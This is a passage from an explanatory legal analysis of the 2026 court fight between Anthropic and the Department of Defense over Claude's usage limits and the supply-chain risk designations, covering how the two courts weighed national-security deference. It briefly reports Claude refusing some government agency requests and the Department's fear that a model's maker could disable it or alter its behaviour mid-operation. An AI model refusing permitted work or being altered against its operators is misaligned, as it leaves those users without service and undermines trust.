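# Courts as arbiters of disputes between AI developers and national security agencies

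## The 2026 dispute and how it reached two courts

Disputes between AI developers and national security agencies are mostly about who decides how soldiers and intelligence officers may use a model that a private company built. The company sells access under a contract that includes a usage policy, which lists things the customer agrees not to do. An agency that dislikes the policy can bargain or buy elsewhere, like any customer, but it also has legal powers that other customers lack, including the power to exclude a company from government work on security grounds. In the United States, a company can challenge such an exclusion in federal court, where judges must decide how closely to examine the government's security reasons.

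The main American case began in 2026 as a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and the US Department of Defense (the Department), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and the Department declared the company a supply-chain risk. This designation, a formal finding that buying from a company endangers government systems, lets an agency exclude the company. The government had never applied it to an American company before, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a note for contractors by the law firm Mayer Brown.

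### Claude in the Department

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Judge Rita Lin, who sits on the federal trial court for northern California, collected them in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), her final ruling in one of the two cases that followed.

US defense and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partner companies. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it let the Department use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence, mount offensive cyber operations and do certain kinds of intelligence collection. It never permitted mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a human decision.

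Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Department typed into the model and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it relied on the Department to comply. Separately, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests. In 2025 Claude refused some from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. Judge Lin thought the episode proved little, but *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the appeals judges who later sided with the Department counted such refusals in its favor.

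For a long time, the Department did not treat the two limits as a danger. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Judge Lin found no document from before March 2, 2026 in which the Department identified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

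### From negotiation to ultimatum

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Department started discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and wanted to replace them with a clause letting the Department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

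On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the Department buys AI services. Any concession to Anthropic would then have been an exception to the Secretary's own rule, which probably made the talks harder.

Those talks took place by email from December 4 to March 4, between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei's main argument was about reliability. He told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably enough, given the consequences of a mistake, and that it might gather more information about Americans than the user intended if used for mass surveillance. On January 15 he wrote that Anthropic's proposals were based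 on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that the company was "not second-guessing" the Department's expertise in running operations.

Anthropic's position did not rest only on test results. The company also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An "all lawful uses" clause could not meet that objection, because a promise to obey the law does not close any gaps in it. Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

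The Department's argument was about control. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account of the meeting the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns and who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Heck says he did not mention Claude being unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Department, the Department's partners and every other agency, or compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act.

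Amodei responded publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", and that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the Department's terms.

The two sides disagreed over whether Anthropic's limits amounted to a "veto." Hegseth thought any term stricter than the law gave a supplier a say in how the military fights. Anthropic saw its two limits, fixed in advance and known to both sides, as ordinary terms of sale. Michael later offered evidence for the Department's view in a March 24 court declaration. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December 4 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of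 the limits. If that is right, the company would have had a part in live decisions, but only when the Department wanted to do something the contract ruled out.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before Hegseth's deadline had passed, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Department and others to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Hegseth followed on X at 5:14 p.m., fourteen minutes after the deadline. In the post, attached to Anthropic's *Petition for Review* (2026), he accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He directed the Department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain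 risk and announced, in a decision he called final, that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### The two letters

The paperwork followed on Monday, March 2, when Michael signed a four-page memorandum setting out the risk. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Anthropic received two letters dated March 3, each resting on a different statute, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (2026).

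Michael's memorandum is the fullest statement of the Department's reasons from the time. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation if the company felt its limits had been crossed. He described the danger as growing when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions, then became "increasingly hostile" in the press while private talks were still going on. Last, he wrote, its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. This last claim concerned an Anthropic executive's remark to a software vendor, and Amodei had told the Department before February 27 that the company had no objection to that use. Judge Lin noted that Michael was himself negotiating the contract with Anthropic while he assessed the risk it posed. The talks continued, and on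 March 4 Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close here".

One of the letters invoked 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a defense procurement law. That designation bars Anthropic, as contractor or subcontractor, from purchases for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, for commanding forces or inside weapons. The other letter invoked 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That designation covers a wider range of goods, including general information technology, telecommunications services and products with embedded software, although the Department applied it only to its own purchases. Although the two statutes define the risk differently, both letters described the exclusion in almost identical words, as necessary to protect national security and on the basis that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".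 Both designations took effect at once, and on March 5 the Department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Neither letter went as far as Hegseth's post. Mayer Brown advised contractors that the Section 3252 rules left them free to deal with Anthropic commercially outside their covered defense work, and the government later conceded that no statute supported the ban on "any commercial activity". The order to civilian agencies rested on the President's post, not on a designation. According to Wiley Rein, by April the government had issued no exclusion order under the 2018 law and no government-wide instructions for carrying out the post. Many agencies had obeyed it anyway, some within hours.

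### Why there were two cases

A company that wants to challenge a federal agency normally starts in a district court, the trial level of the federal system, but Congress prescribed a different route for Section 4713. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company notified of an exclusion under the 2018 law has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. The company doesn't go to a trial court first. Congress created no such route for Section 3252, so a challenge to that letter belonged in district court.

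Anthropic therefore had to split its challenge. On March 9 it petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the Section 4713 designation and sued over the Section 3252 designation in the US District Court for the Northern District of California (the California court). Anthropic explained in a footnote to its petition that the D.C. Circuit had no power to review the Section 3252 decision directly.

The California court heard a broad case against the Department and many other agencies, covering the President's post, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 papers. The D.C. Circuit reviewed a single determination. In its brief there, Anthropic (2026) traced that determination to three documents: Hegseth's post, the notice it received on March 4, and a formal "Determination" dated March 3 that did not reach the company until March 19, ten days after it had sued. Hegseth's post was thus evidence in both cases,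 but a victory in one court could not cancel the designation before the other. In September, after the California ruling, the government told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", as MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported.

### How a court reviews an agency

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, a court must set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or contrary to law, including one that exceeds the agency's statutory powers or skips a required procedure. It may not set a decision aside merely because another would have been better. Under settled law, a decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important side of the problem,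 gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence, or gave a pretext instead of its real reason. The challenger must prove the fault. Courts defer further on national security, giving weight to the executive's judgment instead of deciding the question afresh. Anthropic's petition to the D.C. Circuit relied on much the same grounds for setting a decision aside, which Congress had written into the 2018 law.

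Courts normally consider only the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided. This rule keeps judges from retrying the agency's decision with new witnesses and keeps the agency from inventing better reasons later. However, a court may look at outside material to understand a technical subject, or when the challenger has shown signs that the agency acted in bad faith. Judge Lin used both exceptions to admit a declaration on how Anthropic deploys its models, along with Michael's "very close" email.

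Anthropic also brought constitutional claims in both courts, and these have different legal tests. For a First Amendment retaliation claim, a company must first show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government must then prove it would have done the same without the speech. Under the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, the government generally must give a company notice and a chance to answer before taking away something the law protects, unless there is real urgency. The California court looked beyond the administrative record on these claims, which matters when a court has to determine officials' actual motives.

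A court that finds a violation can declare the action unlawful, cancel (vacate) it, or issue an injunction forbidding officials to carry it out. It can also send the decision back to the agency and leave it in force meanwhile. The D.C. Circuit did this in August 2026 with the Department's listing of Hesai as a "Chinese military company", because it found only procedural errors. While a case is pending, a court can issue a preliminary injunction, which stops the conduct, or a stay, which suspends the decision. No court in this dispute had to consider forcing the Department to keep Claude. Anthropic did not claim a right to the Department's business, and Judge Lin's orders left the Department free to change suppliers by lawful means.

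On August 27, 2026, the California court granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without trial, on most of its claims. It held that the Section 3252 designation and the February 27 directives were unlawful retaliation. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge to the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one, as Stanciuc reported. On October 13, the company asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

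## The case for leaving the decision to the executive

Two of the three judges on the D.C. Circuit panel, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the Section 4713 designation because they thought the Secretary of Defense was entitled to assess the danger for himself. Their ruling is the fullest judicial defense so far of the view that the executive should decide which AI suppliers the military can trust and judges should seldom overrule its decisions.

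Someone can favor leaving the decision to the executive and still accept judicial review. Joel Thayer, a lawyer and senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, wrote the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit case, while fifteen supported Anthropic. After the California court ruled for the company in August, Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, agreed with Judge Lin that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But he argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

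The disagreement is mostly about how much weight courts should give the Secretary's judgment. Those who favor giving it great weight argue that the Constitution puts the executive in command of the armed forces and that judges lack the information and training to assess military risks. They also argue that a ruling that wrongly weakens the military does more harm than one that wrongly costs a company some sales, and that no company has a right to the government's business.

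### Command of the forces

Article II of the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and the Secretary of Defense runs the military under him. Voters can remove a president whose conduct of a war they dislike, but they have no say in a software company's usage policy. Thayer therefore wants the terms of war set by "those most accountable to the American people". On this reasoning, it doesn't matter whether Anthropic is right that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Officials must decide whether to accept the risks of a lawful use, and a company that dislikes their decision can turn down the work. Thayer argues that the company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto over lawful operations".

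The classic precedent is *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). In 1934, Congress let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. He imposed one, and prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright company with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given the president too much of its power. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that Congress may leave the president more discretion in foreign affairs than in domestic affairs.

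Justice George Sutherland went further in his *Curtiss-Wright* opinion and called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in its foreign relations. Executive branch lawyers have quoted that phrase ever since, but the Court did not need it to decide the case, because Congress had authorized Roosevelt's action. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to read *Curtiss-Wright* as freeing the president from the ordinary checks of Congress.

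*Curtiss-Wright* helps the Department up to a point, because Hegseth also acted under a statute and the case supports reading such a grant of power generously. But Congress attached conditions to Section 4713, including a written finding, notice to the company and court review. Members of Congress answer to voters too, so Thayer's point about accountability supports enforcing those conditions as much as it supports trusting the Secretary.

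### Information and expertise

A judge deciding whether a supplier might fail the military next year must make predictions about a company, a technology and an enemy, usually from a few documents. Officials have intelligence reports and operational experience, and they must deal with the consequences.

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) is the main authority here. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a Navy base that serviced Trident nuclear submarines. The Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal record, then dismissed him because the job required one. He took his case to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. The Supreme Court held, five to three, that the board could not re-examine the clearance decision. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that deciding whether to grant one requires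 predicting a person's behavior, which outsiders are badly placed to do.

The Department has the same kind of worry about Anthropic. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested to the D.C. Circuit in May that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

But *Egan* is about one worker's access to secrets, and Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance. Blackmun also made an exception for cases in which Congress "specifically has provided otherwise", as it did in the 2018 law by letting an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit. Less than four months after *Egan*, the Court held in *Webster v. Doe* that a dismissed CIA employee could bring constitutional claims, even though a statute let the agency's director dismiss any employee when he thought it advisable.

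*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) bears on how far a court may look behind a stated security reason. The Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, President Trump's restrictions on entry by nationals of eight countries, most of them with Muslim majorities. The challengers had quoted his campaign promises to keep Muslims out. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the immigration statute required the president to make a finding, but not to explain it in enough detail for judges to retest it. On the claim of religious discrimination, Roberts considered the president's statements but asked only whether a security reason independent of hostility to Muslims could plausibly explain the policy.

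If a court applied that test to Anthropic, Hegseth's insults would hardly matter, since a military would plausibly worry about a supplier that refuses its terms. But *Hawaii* concerned the admission of foreigners, where the Court has long deferred most to the other branches, and a policy that did not mention religion. The designation named one American company, days after officials had denounced it. The Court in *Hawaii* also decided both claims rather than declining to hear the case.

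Katsas and Rao added a reason specific to AI. At the May argument, Katsas suggested that even setting aside "all the crazy rhetoric" and the dispute over whether Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, the Department would still have a model it could not predict. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, which reported that both judges doubted they could legally second-guess Hegseth. If even a model's maker cannot fully foresee what it will do, a judge is in no position to tell the Department that its fears are groundless.

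That may be true, but as Axios pointed out, other companies' models are opaque too, so opacity cannot explain why the Department excluded only Anthropic. The company differed from the others in its dispute over terms, a subject judges know well.

Anthropic also had support from national security experts. Those who filed briefs for it included former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former Secretary of Defense Leon Panetta. The argument for deference can survive their disagreement because they no longer see current intelligence or answer for current operations. But it then depends more on the authority of current officials than on their superior knowledge.

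### The cost of a mistake

When a court is unsure whether the Department is right, wrongly lifting the designation might lead to a system failing in combat, while wrongly letting it stand would cost Anthropic money. When the D.C. Circuit panel refused in April to suspend the designation, it described Anthropic's side of the balance as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called that order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to the Fox News article *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

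One problem with this comparison is that a wrongful exclusion can weaken the military too, by taking away a tool whose capabilities Hegseth himself had praised. A more serious problem is that it assumes the Department would have been stuck with Claude without the designation. Judge Lin's orders took away the Department's power to label the company a danger but left it free to change suppliers. The phrase "a single private company" may also understate Anthropic's potential losses. The company gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

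The government's freedom to choose its suppliers is the least controversial part of the argument. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court turned away steel producers who objected to the wage rules for federal contracts and said that the government, like a private business, may decide with whom it deals. Anthropic agrees. But this freedom is also a reason to doubt that the Department needed a special security power. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, concluded that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". It noted that the Department could tell prime contractors on specific contracts not to use Anthropic, and in an extreme case could seek to debar the company, which means formally excluding it from government contracting under the ordinary rules.

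The Supreme Court held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that a contractor with no right to a government contract can still have a right not to lose it as punishment for speech. The case involved a Kansas trash hauler who said he had lost his county contract for criticizing the commissioners.

### Why the Secretary could make a "clean break"

The majority's ruling is narrower than the general argument because Katsas tied it to the text of Section 4713 and the evidence. In his opinion, on file with the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, he found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that Claude posed a risk. He relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into the model, and on the times those restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract barred a use of Claude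 in an ongoing operation abroad.

That dispute shows how deference works in practice. It began with the Anthropic executive's remark that Emil Michael had cited in his memorandum. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says that press reports Anthropic itself put into the record identified the software vendor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the episode had been a misunderstanding, while Michael wrote that it raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. A judge deciding the question afresh would have to determine who was right, but Katsas only had to ask whether the episode could reasonably have left the Department uncertain, and he thought it had.

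Section 4713 requires the Secretary to find a risk and also to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available" to reduce it. The Department might have taken a narrower measure, such as barring Claude from weapons and combat planning while keeping it for office work, or barring it only from certain contractors' projects.

Katsas answered that the Secretary, having identified the risk, could choose a "clean break" over a "granular inquiry" into everything the prime contractors might do with the model, which would have been slow and costly, with no certain result. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but Katsas replied that it shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Department could not avoid new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". If the danger comes from the maker's control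 over every update, it is present in every use of the model, and the Department would have to sort safe uses from unsafe ones again with each release.

The statute gives this reading some support. Congress required that no narrower measure be *reasonably* available, which is less than requiring that none exist. A Secretary who believes a danger is present can sensibly say that a remedy needing months of study is not reasonably available.

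By this reasoning, a total ban becomes easier to justify the more widely the Department and its contractors use a product, because a use-by-use inquiry would take longer. For a widely used supplier, the requirement would barely restrain the Department. Congress also seems to have expected agencies to look at alternatives, since both supply-chain statutes require the agency to tell congressional committees which less intrusive measures it considered and why they were not reasonably available. The company pointed out the contradiction between keeping Claude for up to six months and forbidding contractors to use it, and the Department might have used that time for the inquiry. However, withdrawing from any embedded system takes time, and a slow exit does not prove that the risk was imaginary.

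Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California came to the opposite conclusion. The Section 3252 designation required the same finding about less intrusive measures. When she issued a preliminary injunction in March, she found that the Department had skipped the safeguards Congress prescribed, including considering such measures. By August the Department had submitted its administrative record, which she called "slim" in her final ruling.

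Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's conclusions under Section 3252, because that law defines the risk more narrowly. That difference explains why the two courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk at all, but not why they disagreed over narrower measures, where the two statutes have the same requirement. There, the judges differed over how much an agency has to show. Lin looked for evidence that the Department had considered alternatives, while Katsas accepted a reason why considering them in detail would have been impractical.

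### Civilian agencies and private business

Most of the argument for deference is about war, but the government's actions against Anthropic went well beyond it. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the agencies that moved to drop Claude after President Trump's post included the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The president's power to command troops is a poor reason for courts to defer to a decision about which AI models civilian agencies may use.

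The Supreme Court set a limit of this kind in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Harry Truman had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, arguing that the army needed the steel. The Court held that his powers as commander in chief did not let him take over private industry at home without authority from Congress. In a concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson dismissed much of the *Curtiss-Wright* opinion as unnecessary to its result.

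The government's lawyers did not claim that much deference over private business. They conceded that Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" had no basis in statute, and they confirmed in the California court that the designation leaves contractors free to use Claude for work outside the Department, Jones Walker reported. The designation also does not cover a contractor who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under a general license to write software that incidentally ends up in a Department system.

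The result is less clear for civilian agencies. Judge Lin blocked the President's order on the ground that it punished Anthropic for its speech, but the only claim of Anthropic's that she rejected was that he had exceeded his own authority. A president who told civilian agencies to drop a supplier for some other reason might well have more latitude. The head of any executive agency, civilian or military, can also use Section 4713 to exclude a supplier of information technology. A health secretary could therefore rely on the majority's reading of the statute, though not on the command of the armed forces.

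### Who decided what the statute means

Courts often defer to an agency's view of the facts, but they have less room to defer to its view of the law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, even where the text is ambiguous and the agency's reading is reasonable. If Katsas and Rao had simply adopted the Secretary's definition of a supply-chain risk, they would have been open to reversal on that ground alone.

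The majority interpreted the statute itself instead of deferring to the Department's reading. The clearest account comes from a critic of the decision, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that joined a brief for Anthropic. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA lawyer Burke Kappler, describes how the majority analyzed the statute's verbs in detail and concluded that the law requires no bad motive. The majority's call for "more deference" concerned the Department's "assessments of national security", not its reading of the statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. This criticism assumes that the judges interpreted the law themselves. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, did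 call the result "the Secretary's sterilized definition", but judges can agree with an agency without deferring to it.

So the majority deferred only when it applied the law to Anthropic. In practice, that may still leave courts little to do. Once the definition covers a supplier who openly enforces its own contract, nearly everything depends on whether the danger is serious and whether anything short of a ban would reduce it, and the majority left both judgments to the Secretary. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic says this gives him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That overstates it somewhat, since the majority examined the evidence and considered the company's claims about notice and free speech before rejecting them. A designation with no evidence behind it would presumably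 still fail.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, counts three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed panel rulings that had favored the executive, and thinks the full court will probably rehear Anthropic's case.

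## The case for testing the government's reasons

The usual reason for deferring to officials about military danger is that they know more about it than judges do. That reason holds only when officials have used their knowledge. If a Secretary of Defense excludes a supplier because he fears sabotage, a court should be slow to redo his assessment. If he excludes it because its chief executive publicly criticized him, his knowledge of warfare played no part, and a judge risks little by looking closely. On this view, a court must find out whether the decision relied on expertise before it decides how much to defer.

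Judge Rita Lin of the California court took this approach in August, when she ruled for Anthropic. She agreed that courts owe the government deference on weighty security questions. But she found that officials' words and actions at the time showed that they wanted to make a public example of the company, and she refused to treat national security as a "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, an essay published on the national security law site Just Security before her final ruling, gives the most general statement of the same view.

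Groups with different politics sided with Anthropic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) in the California court with the libertarian Cato Institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group. In the D.C. Circuit, the ACLU's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) sought permission for the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology to argue for early relief. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket also lists a brief from 149 former judges. The former judges' support is some evidence against the claim that judges cannot do this work, though they would be expected to have a favorable view of courts.

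### Looking behind a security reason

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a human rights group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to settle disputes peacefully through international law. The State Department had listed the party as a foreign terrorist organization, and a federal statute made it a crime to give such organizations "material support", including training. The Supreme Court upheld the ban by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts gave weight to the government's view that even peaceful help can free a group's resources for violence, but he wrote that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role" and decided for himself what the First Amendment protects.

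Judge Lin quoted that line, although the government won that case. *Humanitarian Law Project* supports her view that courts decide the constitutional question, but *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the better precedent on how skeptical a judge should be about the government's factual predictions.

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. But the evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the Supreme Court, found that Ross could reasonably have chosen to add the question. But he wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naivete from which ordinary citizens are free", and the Court sent the decision back, by five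 votes to four, because the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived".

A court can set aside a decision as pretextual even if the evidence would have supported it on honest grounds. In Anthropic's case, Judge Gregory Katsas's finding in the D.C. Circuit that the Department had "ample support" for seeing a risk therefore does not by itself show that the Department acted because of that risk. Under the limits Roberts set, a decision is not unlawful merely because an official came to the question with a preference or had unstated reasons alongside the stated one.

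The census case came a year after the Court deferred to the president's security rationale in *Trump v. Hawaii*. Just Security tries to reconcile the two by asking whether the government made an operational judgment or imposed a legal penalty, whether the consequence fits the stated danger, and whether the record supports or contradicts the government's explanation. Under this test, courts would defer strongly to a decision to keep Claude out of military systems, but not to a threat against every contractor that deals with Anthropic, because the threat punishes the company in markets where the military has no operational interest.

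Justice Clarence Thomas objected in the census case that this kind of review would let political opponents tie up any decision by alleging bad faith. The essay answers that judges would only compare an official explanation with the record, as they do all the time, and would leave the executive to weigh intelligence. That answer is fair where the record is public and contradicts itself, but less convincing where the important evidence is secret. The government could then defeat the test by classifying more.

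The essay argues that courts should leave decisions about access to classified information to the executive, but it also relies on a case in which a court overturned one. Judge Amir Ali ordered the government to restore the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, after finding that it had revoked the clearance to punish him for that work. The explanation must be that courts can still hear constitutional claims even in this area, as the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe*. If so, courts can review decisions in the operational core for retaliation, though with a stronger presumption in the government's favor.

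The test is also harder to apply to the Section 4713 designation, which the essay does not discuss. That designation covers only the Department's own purchases and the work contractors do for it, so it looks much more like an operational judgment than the ban on "any commercial activity" did.

### Speech, chill and motive

The government's first defense to the retaliation claim in California was that the case involved only a contract negotiation, not speech. Judge Lin rejected this. Amodei had published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. He gave the *New York Times* an interview on the subject on February 12, and on February 26 he publicly explained why Anthropic was refusing the Department's terms. Lin relied on *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), a case about union fees, in which the Supreme Court held that bargaining with a government can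 involve speech of great public concern. The surveillance of Americans is surely a matter of public concern if public employees' benefits are.

The government did not dispute that its measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking. More than one hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it, and 38 people working at major AI companies told the court that the measures would chill professional debate about the dangers of AI.

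Judge Lin based her view of the government's motive on the timing of the measures and on what officials wrote. The measures came the day after Amodei's public statement. President Trump and Secretary Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the Department. Lin took this to mean putting public pressure on it, since the private emails had been courteous and Amodei had offered to help it switch suppliers. She also thought it made little sense to announce the punishment on social media before the formal process had begun, unless the aim was to make an example of the company.

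Her reading of "strong-arm" is plausible, but the posts also support another. Trump complained that Anthropic wanted to force the Department to obey its "Terms of Service", and Hegseth complained of a "veto". Both complaints are about the contract. Under Secretary Emil Michael's memorandum is better evidence for her, because he listed Anthropic's hostility in the press among the reasons the risk had grown. That makes it hard to argue that speech played no part.

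### Would the Department have acted anyway?

The government then had to show that it would have taken the same steps without the speech, not just that it lawfully could have. Its lawyers argued that the Department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term and said nothing. They pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment, and that the Department kept negotiating after Amodei's public statements.

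Judge Lin gave three answers. First, the Department had accepted the same restrictions for two years while granting Anthropic security clearances and praising its work, and nobody there had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. Second, private talks were still going well while the government punished Anthropic publicly, so the public part of the dispute was the likelier trigger. Third, the government's own lawyers had written that the Department feared tampering "regardless of" its contractual rights, which Lin took as a concession that signing would not have protected Anthropic.

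The last answer is the weakest. Hegseth's ultimatum had made the designation a penalty for refusing the term, so signing would probably have prevented it, whatever the lawyers wrote later. This weakens the claim that the Department feared sabotage, because a company planning sabotage could also have signed. But it also suggests that Hegseth was reacting to the refusal.

Lin also considered whether the government deserved more leeway because it was a customer. In speech disputes between the government and its employees or contractors, courts use the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which weighs the speech against the government's interest in working efficiently. Lin held that the test did not apply because the government had done far more than end a contract. It had cut Anthropic off from every agency, threatened its private business and sent a warning to other companies.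 She applied the test anyway and reached the same result, because even a real fear about military systems could not justify a ban at agencies with no security role.

The closest precedent for the government was a recent ruling by the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from Lin's court. Federal employee unions had challenged an executive order as retaliation, and the judges found that hostile remarks in accompanying talking points were not enough to support the claim, because the government would have issued the order anyway on security grounds. Lin distinguished that case because the hostile language about Anthropic was in the orders themselves.

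At the July 30 hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment. He was "reticent to offer" a yes or no. Joel Thayer, who supports the Department, accepts that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business". Hardly anyone, then, defends a right to punish criticism as such. The disagreement is about whether the government did so.

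### A thin record and changing reasons

Judge Lin also found that the designation was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, partly because the stated reasons looked like a pretext. This finding requires proof that the official reason was not the real one, but not proof that the real reason was speech.

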